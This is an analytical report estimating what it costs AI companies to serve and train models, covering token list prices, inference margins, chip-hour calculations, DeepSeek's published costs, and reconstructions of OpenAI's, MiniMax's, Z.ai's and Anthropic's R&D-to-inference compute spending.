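List prices are public. The first four rows below come from the companies' own pages, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Google's page gave the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026, and Emergent's *Claude Fable 5 Pricing* quotes Anthropic's list price for Opus 4.8. All figures are in dollars per million tokens. The last two columns apply the second procedure to output tokens.

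| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Cost at 50% margin | Cost at 85% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | 20.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 | 25.00 | 7.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 1.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.00 | 0.20 | 12.00 | 6.00 | 1.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 25.00 | 12.50 | 3.75 |

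Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) lists Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon at $2 for input and $10 for output, with both prices due to double on 1 December. A price can therefore double without any change in the model or the chips.

The relative prices in these lists follow the engineering fairly closely. Output costs five or six times as much as input, and Erdil estimates that chip utilisation is three to five times lower in decoding than in prefill. Cached input is cheap because the server has kept the keys and values from an earlier request with the same opening and can skip prefill for that part. Google also charges $4.50 an hour to store a million tokens of context for Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than twice what it charges to process them once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists twice the input price for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens.

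The list price is an unreliable ceiling on the cost of serving tokens. A provider may sell below cost to win customers. More often, the ceiling is far too high because few customers pay the headline price for most of their tokens. Epoch AI assumes that a typical request from a coding agent has 25,000 input tokens, 80% of them cached, and 1,000 output tokens. On Fable 5.2, that request costs 8.4 cents, excluding the charge for writing to the cache. This averages $3.23 per million tokens, less than a tenth of the output price. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates an even wider gap for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. The model lists at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, but customers pay an average of 1.3 cents per million tokens because nearly all of their traffic is cached input.

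Discounts for work that can wait give a tighter upper limit on cost. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, but $25 if the customer let it process the requests in bulk. If Anthropic didn't lose money on bulk requests, serving them cost at most $25 per million output tokens. Prices for a single model can vary more widely, as with GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI lists four output prices from $25 to $300 per million tokens.

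### How uncertain the margins are

The second procedure needs a number that AI companies rarely publish. The most specific recent estimates come from SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. In May 2026, it estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to more than 70% (reported in Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic backers eye $2 trillion valuation. Its projected Q2 revenue was $10.9B*). It later put the margin on Opus 4.8 above 85%. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's margin is 50% across the GPT models and thinks that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost.

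At Opus 4.8's output price of $25 per million tokens, a margin of 38% implies a cost of $15.50 per million tokens, 70% implies $7.50 and 85% implies $3.75. The estimate is more sensitive to errors in the margin when the margin is high. A five-point error changes the cost by a tenth at a 50% margin and by a third at 85%. A margin of "above 85%" also sets no lower limit on the cost, which would be $2.50 at a margin of 90%.

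These estimates are outsiders' reconstructions. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, explain that SemiAnalysis builds its figures from the bottom up, by product, price tier and type of customer, and they cite a *Wall Street Journal* article on Anthropic's finances as confirmation. Agreement on a company's totals would be reassuring, but it would not establish the margin on one model. That margin also can't be read directly from a company-wide compute expense such as Anthropic's.

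Even a correct average margin may not apply to output tokens. It covers a mix of input, cached input and output, which have different margins, and it reflects the discounts that large customers negotiate. Including the cost of serving free users would lower it. Multiplying the output price by one minus the average margin therefore gives only an approximate cost, and for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra the margin itself comes from other models. Their serving costs could plausibly lie between the values in the last two columns of the table, or some way outside that range.

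### Starting from the chips

The third procedure calculates the cost from what the chips cost per hour and how many tokens they produce, so it does not need the margin. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) describes a cluster of 96 chips running DeepSeek-R1 that produces 2,787 output tokens per second per chip, or 963 million an hour in total. The chips cost $252 an hour to own and run, so a million tokens cost 26 cents. The same paper gives a cost of $9.41 per million tokens for a set-up serving a hundred users at 6 tokens per second each, which is slower than most people read. That works out to about $20 an hour, roughly the cost of one eight-chip server at the cluster's rate. Almost all of the difference in cost per token comes from the size of the batch.

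Few providers publish their throughput, but Erdil's full model can be used to estimate it. The model adds cache reads, communication between chips and fixed delays to the simple formula, then searches for the cheapest arrangement for serving a given model at each token speed. Erdil assumes that H100s cost $2 an hour, reach 70% of their peak arithmetic speed and 75% of their peak memory speed, and handle short conversations. To choose a token speed, he assumes that customers will pay much more for faster tokens, and he sets the strength of that preference to match market prices.

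For DeepSeek-V3, the best arrangement has 54 chips serving 247 users at 116 tokens per second each. That is 247 × 116 / 54 = 531 tokens per second per chip, or 1.9 million an hour, which at $2 per chip-hour comes to $1.05 per million tokens. Erdil gives $1.10, and the difference is mostly rounding. He estimates $1.31 for Llama 3.1 405B and $4.53 for GPT-4, whose design he took from a leak. The FLOP method gives a training cost of $53 million for Llama 3.1 405B, also on H100s at $2 an hour, so its million-token ratio is about 40 million. Counting operations instead of dollars gives 47 million.

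The model requires a network's architecture as an input, and the leading American companies keep theirs secret, so it cannot be applied directly to Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. It also assumes that servers are run well. Epoch AI's similar model of Kimi K2.6 overestimated the output in real benchmark runs by a factor of five on average, though by less at high throughput. Epoch then fitted its model to 111 of those runs, which put memory bandwidth at only 30% of its peak and lowered the estimate for a rack of 72 chips from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

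Measured throughput goes out of date quickly. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report that the serving performance of DeepSeek V4 improved a hundredfold within 26 days. Hardly any of that gain can have come from new chips, which suggests that the first measurements reflected unfinished software more than the model itself. A cost estimate made in the first week would have been badly wrong by the second month.

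### The falling price of a given ability

Serving answers of the same quality has become much cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for equivalent performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold per year, though the rate varied widely between tasks. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) attributes the higher rate in its title to Epoch.

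Comparing models by price per token can be misleading if one writes ten times as many tokens as another to solve the same problem. *Cost-of-Pass* instead measures the expected cost of a correct solution, and finds that this cost roughly halved every few months over a year for complex quantitative tasks. If it halved every four months, it would fall eightfold in a year.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives several reasons for the decline. Better training lets a small model match an older, larger one, developers can train a small model on a large one's answers, and serving software keeps improving. Of these, only better software makes an existing model cheaper to run. A 2024 model also benefits from better chips, but the rest of the decline comes from newer models, which have their own training costs. Applying the full decline of three to ten times a year to one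 model's serving cost would therefore exaggerate how fast its million-token ratio rises.

The best models have not become cheap in the same way. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell very fast, but it also notes that much of the progress in top scores came from using more expensive models, and newer models often reason at greater length before they answer. Price cuts between successive flagships have been more modest. Anthropic lowered the price of output from $50 to $40 per million tokens between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI charged half as much for GPT-6 Sol as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can't tell how much of either cut came from lower costs and how much from a thinner margin.

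### DeepSeek's two bills

DeepSeek has published both a training cost and a serving cost, both for the same type of chip at the same assumed hourly price. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million H800-hours for training V3, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. The hours are credible. By the training rule, V3 needed 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and doing that in the reported hours implies using 33% of the chip's 16-bit peak. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million hours from its own formulas.

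Over the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time, V3 and the reasoning model R1 together occupied an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, according to DeepSeek's text as reposted in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $87,072. Lee, in *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?*, puts long-term rental of the comparable H100 at $1.75 to $2.50 an hour, which would make the total $76,000 to $109,000.

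In that time the servers handled 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from the cache, and 168 billion output tokens, as The Decoder reports. The cost per million depends on which tokens share the bill:

| Tokens counted | Number in the day | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|
| All input and output | 776 billion | $0.11 |
| Output, and input not read from the cache | 434 billion | $0.20 |
| Output only | 168 billion | $0.52 |

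The last row overstates the cost of generating a token because it includes the cost of processing prompts. Server speeds can be used to separate the two costs. Each server handled about 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill or 14,800 output tokens per second in decoding, so at $16 per server per hour, a million input tokens cost 6 cents and a million output tokens cost 30 cents. Multiplied by the day's traffic, these rates add up to $87,115, within $50 of the published daily cost.

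The 30-cent figure can also be used to check the other procedures. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 at the time, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, so the list price was a valid upper bound on the cost but about seven times too high as an estimate. Erdil's figure of $1.10 for V3 is nearly four times too high. Most of that gap probably comes from speed, since his setup gives each user 116 tokens per second and DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22.

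The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* repeats DeepSeek's calculation that the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027 at R1's prices. The 545% is profit divided by cost. Divided by revenue, the same profit gives a gross margin of 84.5%, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate for Opus 4.8. DeepSeek's actual revenue was substantially lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. A provider that collects the full price on every token can clearly reach a margin of 85%, but a company with free users and large discounts may not.

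At the rate of that February day, serving V3 and R1 for 64 days would cost as much as V3's final training run ($5.576 million divided by $87,072 a day). The rental price doesn't affect this result, because dividing 2.788 million training chip-hours by 43,536 serving chip-hours a day also gives 64 days.

In 64 days at that rate, the servers would process about 28 trillion tokens, not counting cached input. That is 1.9 times the number V3 was trained on, whereas by the rules of thumb, serving should cost as much as training at three times. The costs matched sooner because the chips achieved about 10% of their 8-bit peak in serving, against 16% in training, which made a served token cost more than a third as much as a training token. The million-token ratio is 28 million on this count of tokens, or 19 million for output alone.

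The 64-day figure compares the cost of serving both V3 and R1 with the cost of training V3 alone. R1 is V3 with further training, which the $5.576 million does not cover. DeepSeek acknowledges that the sum also excludes earlier research and the experiments behind V3's design. If the final run accounted for a tenth of DeepSeek's development spending, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, serving costs would have taken 640 days to match the total. No public figure shows whether that share is right for DeepSeek.

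The serving estimate uses data from a single day, about a month after R1 had made DeepSeek famous, and traffic may have been much lower before and higher or lower afterward. The estimate also covers only the chips assigned to serving. DeepSeek moved some of them to research and training at night, when demand fell. A company that couldn't do this would have paid for the day's peak of 278 servers around the clock, which would have cost $106,752 a day and matched the cost of the training run in 52 days. DeepSeek also released the weights of both models publicly, and its accounts exclude the tokens that other companies produced with them. Counting those tokens would shorten the time it took for the total cost of serving V3 and R1 to match the cost of the training run.

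## Reconstructing OpenAI's training and inference bills

People often claim that by 2024 the leading AI companies spent at least as much on inference as on training. OpenAI is the best company to test this on, because the press has reported more of its internal finances than any rival's. Depending on the source, OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute was between 0.75 and 2.8 times its spending on inference. The main sources roughly agree that it spent about $7 billion on compute that year, but they disagree about what some $2 billion of it was for.

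### Where compute appears in the accounts

OpenAI's audited accounts divide its costs among four lines, but have no separate lines for training and inference. The independent journalist Ed Zitron published figures from the accounts in June 2026, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. People familiar with the numbers confirmed them to the *Financial Times*, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026).

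| Line in the accounts | 2024 | 2025 | Compute it may include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | Inference for paying customers |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | Training, experiments, perhaps some inference for free users |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | Perhaps some inference for free users |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | Very little |
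| Total | $12.48 billion | $33.98 billion | |

Dividing OpenAI's research and development (R&D) spending by its cost of revenue gives 2.9 for 2024 and 2.6 for 2025. Neither ratio compares compute alone, because R&D spending also includes researchers' pay, their shares in the company and the data OpenAI buys. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2025 at $8.3 billion, or 43% of the audited R&D total.

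Cost of revenue also mixes inference with other expenses. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) attributes its growth to inference, but it probably also includes the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI owes Microsoft in return for investment and computing power. On revenue of $13.07 billion, that share would be $2.6 billion. Subtracting it from the $7.5 billion cost of revenue leaves $4.9 billion. This is close to the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on serving paying users in 2025, according to a report cited by Sevilla and colleagues. The same report put OpenAI's total inference spending at over $8 billion. Cost of revenue therefore seems to include inference for paying users only, and about $4 billion of inference for free users must be recorded elsewhere in the accounts.

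Sevilla and colleagues thought the cost of free users' inference was in sales and marketing. They had seen one report that OpenAI spent $300 million on sales and marketing in 2024, and another that it spent $2 billion in the first half of 2025, nearly double the total for 2024, which implies a 2024 total of just over $1 billion. Both reports could be right if only the second one's figures included free users' inference, since the free version of ChatGPT is OpenAI's main form of advertising. Later audited accounts support this only in part. They give a 2024 total of $1.11 billion, which matches the second report. But in 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main supplier of compute, just $527 million under sales and marketing. Most of the free users' inference must have run on other companies' chips or been counted under another line, perhaps R&D. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, in *OpenAI's First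 Half Results*, attribute much of the cash OpenAI used up in early 2025 to R&D costs "for developing artificial intelligence and for running ChatGPT", which could mean that the company counts some of ChatGPT's running costs as R&D.

OpenAI's accounts leave out some of the inference run on its models. Microsoft runs the models in its own products, such as Copilot, and sells access to them through its Azure cloud service. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Microsoft paid for this computation before 2026 and gave OpenAI 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI thinks this computation could require up to a quarter as much computing capacity as OpenAI uses. Anthropic books the full revenue from sales through cloud companies and pays for the compute, so the two companies' inference bills cover different things.

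### Three accounts of 2024

In mid-2024 the technology news site The Information used internal financial data to estimate that OpenAI could lose $5 billion that year. According to a summary of the report in the newsletter The Deep View, OpenAI had been on track in March to spend at least $4 billion renting the Microsoft servers that ran ChatGPT and its other models. It had planned to spend $800 million on training, including data licences, but then trained more models sooner, and The Information estimated that the cost could reach $3 billion. Dividing the $3 billion for training by the $4 billion for inference gives a ratio of 0.75.

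These figures were forecasts, and the $3 billion was the top of a range. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic lose billions on AI development and operations* reports that Microsoft charged OpenAI $1.30 an hour for an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100. At that price, $4 billion would rent about 350,000 A100s for the year, which gives a rough idea of the scale.

OpenAI gave a much lower inference bill in documents it showed investors that autumn. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position* lists $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference and $500 million for data. Epoch AI used reports that put inference at $1.8 billion and added $1 billion of research compute, amortised over "multiple years".

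Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute by adding the $3 billion training bill to twice the $1 billion research bill. It doubled the research bill because it assumed that OpenAI had spread the cost over two years. It combined research and training because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them. Dividing the $5 billion by $1.8 billion of inference gives a ratio of 2.8. The ratio would be 2.2 without the doubling and 1.7 without any research compute.

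Doubling the $1 billion may overstate or understate OpenAI's 2024 spending. If part of the $1 billion was left over from spending in 2023, OpenAI spent less than $2 billion in 2024. If the period was four years, it spent $4 billion, and the ratio would be 3.9. The audited accounts make a four-year period unlikely. American accounting rules normally require companies to expense research costs in the year they incur them, so $7 billion of R&D compute would have left only $800 million of the $7.81 billion R&D line for everything else, including data, which was expected to cost $500 million.

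The third account, Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* (November 2025), gives quarterly figures for what OpenAI owed Microsoft for inference on Azure. Zitron discussed the figures with a *Financial Times* reporter before publishing them, and OpenAI and Microsoft declined to comment to the newspaper. The bill rose from $547 million in the first quarter of 2024 to $1.47 billion in the fourth. It totaled $3.77 billion for the year, twice the figure in the investor documents. Zitron had no training costs, so any ratio based on his figures has to take R&D spending from another source.

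| Basis for 2024 | R&D compute | Inference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mid-2024 report | $3 billion | $4 billion | 0.75 |
| Investor documents, training only | $3 billion | $1.8 billion | 1.7 |
| Investor documents, with research as amortised | $4 billion | $1.8 billion | 2.2 |
| Investor documents, with research doubled | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 2.8 |
| Azure inference, with training only | $3 billion | $3.77 billion | 0.8 |
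| Azure inference, with research doubled | $5 billion | $3.77 billion | 1.3 |

OpenAI's ratio for 2024 falls below one, meaning it spent more on inference than on training, only if the calculation uses the larger inference estimate of around $4 billion and excludes research compute. Epoch AI's choices give a ratio above one.

### The disputed $2 billion

The $8.8 billion total in the last row of the table is probably impossible, because OpenAI didn't have enough chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI disclosed computing capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, or about 0.4 on average. An H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment draws around 1,450 watts, so 0.4 gigawatts would power 275,000 of them, or 2.4 billion chip-hours over the year. Those hours would have to cost $2.80 each to reach $6.8 billion, the sum of Epoch's $5 billion and the $1.8 billion of inference,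 and $3.60 each to reach $8.8 billion. One-year H100 rentals had fallen from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024, so even $6.8 billion looks high, though OpenAI could have used more chip-hours if most of its new capacity arrived early in the year. For 2025, the same calculation at $2 an hour gives $15 billion, close to the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent.

If OpenAI's total was close to $6.8 billion and $3.77 billion of it was Azure inference, about $3 billion remains for R&D compute. That is almost the same split as in the mid-2024 report, whose two figures add up to $7 billion. So the Azure figures appear to count as inference about $2 billion that Epoch AI counts as R&D.

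OpenAI's spending on Azure inference had already reached $2.3 billion by the end of September 2024, more than the investor documents gave for the whole year, so a bad forecast for the remaining months doesn't explain the difference.

Two uses of a model could count as inference on a bill from Microsoft but not in the documents OpenAI gave investors. One is serving free users, if the documents included only the cost of serving paying customers. The other is research, because OpenAI was developing its first reasoning models in 2024, and a cloud company could reasonably bill the practice answers those models generated during training as inference.

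The leaked figures suggest that OpenAI used a lot of inference for research in 2025. Its Azure inference cost $8.67 billion in the first nine months. But in the audited accounts, its payments to Microsoft outside the R&D line totalled only $6.6 billion for the whole year, including Microsoft's share of revenue. Unless one of the leaks is wrong, OpenAI must have booked at least $2 billion of its Azure inference as R&D.

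Free users can account for some of that, but probably not all. If OpenAI spent only as much on Azure inference in the last quarter of 2025 as in the third, its total for the year was $12.3 billion. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts OpenAI's 2025 inference costs at $8.4 billion, in line with the reported total for free and paying users. That leaves about $3.9 billion, nearly a third of the Azure total, spent on something other than serving users.

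If the same proportion applied in 2024, about $2.6 billion of the $3.77 billion went to serving users. Subtracting this from the $6.8 billion total leaves $4.2 billion for R&D compute and a ratio of 1.6. The estimate uses a proportion from a later year, when OpenAI's products and research were different, so it can only suggest how the sources might fit together.

Other reports suggest an even lower inference cost. The daily expense of running models quadrupled in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which would put the 2024 cost at $2.1 billion, a quarter of the $8.4 billion for 2025. The same article gives OpenAI's adjusted gross margin for 2024 as 40%, which implies costs of $2.2 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion. Both figures are much closer to the one in the investor documents than to the Azure bill. With $2.1 billion of inference and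 the same total, the ratio would be 2.2.

Cash flow is also evidence against treating the whole Azure inference bill as the cost of serving customers. Palazzolo and colleagues report that OpenAI had revenue of $4.3 billion and used up $2.5 billion in cash in the first half of 2025. Those sums total $6.8 billion, so paying its $5 billion Azure inference bill would have left only $1.8 billion for all its training, salaries and marketing. Late payment may explain part of this, since Zitron's figures record costs when OpenAI incurred them, and it still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year. But the figures are easier to reconcile if the R&D bill included some of the inference.

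Readers had already misinterpreted the Azure documents once. The documents put Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's 2024 revenue at $494 million, which implied revenue of $2.5 billion. Zitron presented that as a minimum but could not reconcile it with the $3.7 billion reported elsewhere. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* explains that Microsoft also pays OpenAI a share of its own sales, so the documents probably recorded the difference between the two payments. The audited accounts later confirmed the $3.7 billion. The payment figures could be accurate without measuring what readers assumed, and the same may be true of the inference figures.

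On this evidence, OpenAI probably spent between 1.6 and 2.8 times as much on R&D compute as on inference in 2024. The claim that inference had caught up is plausible only if training excludes experiments. A ratio of 0.8 remains possible if nearly all of the disputed $2 billion was spent on free users. If Microsoft's own use was a quarter of OpenAI's compute, it would have cost around $1.7 billion, and counting it would lower the estimates to between 1.0 and 1.4.

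### An even split in 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that the gap had closed by 2025, with OpenAI dividing its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Of the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing, $8.3 billion went to R&D, slightly less than the $9 billion Epoch had earlier derived from the company's projections. That leaves $8 billion for inference, for an R&D-to-inference ratio of 1.04. The ratio would fall to 0.99 using Sacra's inference estimate of $8.4 billion, and to 0.94 using the $8.8 billion estimate from Sevilla and colleagues.

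Spending on R&D compute grew by two thirds from Epoch AI's figure for 2024, while spending on inference grew about fourfold. The Decoder reports that demand for ChatGPT and for OpenAI's developer services was higher than the company expected, so it had to buy extra capacity at short notice and at higher prices. Part of the increase in inference spending therefore came from higher prices rather than more use.

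OpenAI's payments to Microsoft raise doubts about the even split. The company paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues had estimated the R&D compute from all suppliers at $8.3 billion, plus $600 million for networking and other computing costs, which is $1.7 billion less. There are two obvious ways to explain the excess:

- OpenAI booked some free users' inference as R&D. The even split could then be right, because Epoch AI would have put that computation on the correct side.
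- OpenAI used more R&D compute than the press reports indicated. If all $10.59 billion bought R&D compute and total spending was $16.3 billion, inference cost only $5.7 billion and the ratio was 1.9.

The first explanation fits the small sum that OpenAI paid Microsoft under marketing, while the second is true only if the reported $8 billion for inference is much too high. Epoch AI still estimated an even split in September 2026, three months after the audited figures became public. A ratio near one is the best estimate for 2025, but the Microsoft payments make a higher ratio more likely than I would otherwise expect.

 

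Counting only paying users' inference, $4.5 billion, gives a training-to-inference ratio of 1.8 for the same year. Adding Microsoft's own use to inference, at a quarter of OpenAI's compute, would lower the ratio from the even split to about 0.7.

An annual ratio also compares inference with research that mostly serves later models. To see whether GPT-5 had paid for itself, Sevilla and colleagues instead matched R&D spending before its release with revenue and inference spending after it. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D in the four months before the release in August 2025. Over the next four months, with GPT-5 as its flagship, it took in $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on inference across all its products. The gross profit of $2 billion did not cover the R&D. By their figures, compute made up 55% of R&D spending that year, so the earlier four months included about $2.8 billion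 of R&D compute, 0.7 times the inference spending that followed. When spending is growing this fast, comparing R&D compute with inference even four months later can move the ratio from above one to below one.

### Compute used by each developer

Google and Meta publish no separate compute bills for their AI labs, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each leading developer uses. Its figures for the end of 2025 include both R&D and inference:

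| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from its disclosed power capacity, which reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It converts power into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. A separate estimate from cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the power-based figure. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. If half of OpenAI's compute went to R&D in 2025, it had roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of the year.

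The estimate for Google DeepMind involves more guesswork. Epoch AI calculates that Google owned chips equal to 5 million H100s, of which about 3.4 million were in operation. Google has said that around half its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% of the total, which is 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Google spent $16.8 billion on shared activities, mainly AI research, in 2025, and Epoch takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used around a million H100-equivalents for R&D. Subtracting that from the median total would leave about 600,000 for inference, but the total could be anywhere between 1 million and 2.5 million, so we can infer almost nothing about DeepMind's ratio from this result.

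For Meta, the main difficulty is separating the AI lab's chips from those used by the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI assigns the lab about half of Meta's working chips, with a range of one third to four fifths. Anthropic's figure depends heavily on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. None of these estimates can replace a company's own split between R&D and inference.

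### What has come out for 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that it expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) also reports that the figure was about $30 million in 2017. The 2026 figure is triple that for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. Brockman did not say how OpenAI would divide the money between training and inference.

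Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference in 2026. If the remaining $35.9 billion all went on R&D compute, the ratio would be 2.5, a sharp move back towards R&D. But OpenAI's sales since then make the inference projection look too low. Revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter, with a gross margin of 39%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that revenue rose to $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third.

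If OpenAI's margin stayed at 39%, its direct costs for those three quarters would be $3.5 billion, $4.1 billion and $6.1 billion. The total by the end of September would be $13.7 billion, nearly the projection for the whole year. If fourth-quarter costs matched the third quarter's, the year's total would be $19.8 billion, and the ratio would be about 1.5 if the rest of the $50 billion went to R&D. OpenAI cut some prices steeply in July, which could have reduced its margin and raised the share of revenue spent on inference.

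It is also unclear whether the 39% margin includes the cost of serving free users. The Decoder describes it as an improvement from 33% in 2025, and a 33% margin implies $8.8 billion of costs, which seems to include free users. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) describes it as a fall from 42%, which is close to the margin in the audited accounts, where cost of revenue appears to exclude free users. If the 39% also excludes them, OpenAI's total inference bill is higher than $19.8 billion and its training-to-inference ratio is lower than 1.5.

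Zhang also reports that OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on R&D in the first quarter. That is 2.5 times the $3.5 billion of direct costs, close to the ratio of 2.6 in the audited accounts for 2025. For the second and third quarters, the published figures cover revenue and losses but not R&D. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter implies adjusted costs of $20.9 billion, but no public figure shows how much of that was spent on training or inference compute.

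## Reading the split from company filings: Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai

A company has to publish a prospectus containing its accounts before it can sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over false figures in it, which makes it better evidence than leaked documents, but it may not contain enough information to calculate the annual spending ratio.

The ratio is hard to calculate from company accounts because of how accountants sort costs. They can sort by function, which is the activity a cost paid for, such as research or serving customers. They can also sort by nature, which is what the company bought, such as computing or labour. Calculating the ratio requires both, to find the computing costs within research and within serving customers. OpenAI's accounts do not separate out these computing costs.

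The prospectuses of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai give computing costs for each function. The figures reported from Anthropic's October 2026 filing give its total compute and its total research spending but not how much the two overlap, so they only narrow the ratio to a range.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

When a prospectus has the right tables, the calculation is short:

1. Find the breakdown of R&D expenses and take the computing costs.
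2. Find the breakdown of the cost of revenue and take the computing costs there too.
3. Check that both cover the same period, then divide the first by the second.

Epoch AI took MiniMax's R&D compute spending from page 423 of its prospectus and its inference spending from page 418. The table shows both figures in millions of dollars, next to Epoch's figures for Anthropic, which come from press reports.

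| | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 | 4,500 |
| R&D compute | 142 | 183 | 4,100 |
| Inference | 38 | 9 | 2,700 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 | 2,900, including other costs |
| Other costs | 86 | 48 | – |
| Total expenses | 314 | 312 | 9,700 |
| R&D compute / inference | 3.7 | 20 | 1.5 |

The "other costs" are what remained after Epoch subtracted the rest, and they could include computing for free users if the companies treat it as marketing. Even if all of them were inference, the ratio would be 1.1 for MiniMax and 3.2 for Z.ai, so both companies would still have spent more on R&D compute than on inference. Z.ai's figure also leaves out research run on its own equipment, and including it would raise the company's ratio.

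MiniMax and Z.ai have higher ratios of R&D compute to inference spending than Anthropic, largely because they have fewer users, and inference spending grows with use while research spending does not. MiniMax spent $2.70 on R&D compute for every dollar of revenue and Z.ai spent $6.80, compared with 91 cents at Anthropic. MiniMax also spent more on inference per dollar of revenue than Anthropic, 72 cents compared with 60, so its higher ratio comes entirely from its larger research spending relative to revenue.

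Z.ai is unusual in both respects because it spent only 33 cents on inference per dollar of revenue. A developer pays for little inference if its customers run the models on their own machines. Z.ai also publishes the weights of many of its models, and other companies that run those models pay for the inference themselves.

A ratio of 20 can fall quickly. If Z.ai doubled its spending on R&D compute while its inference spending grew tenfold, the ratio would be 4. Because Z.ai spends so little on inference, the ratio reflects how early the company is in building a business more than what its models cost to run.

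### Checking the press figures for Anthropic

Epoch AI based its estimates for Anthropic in 2025 on financial projections that The Information reported that December. Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. The projections included $4.1 billion for training and a gross margin of 40%. Epoch treated the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, as inference. It calls the estimates somewhat speculative because it could not see which accounting rules the figures followed.

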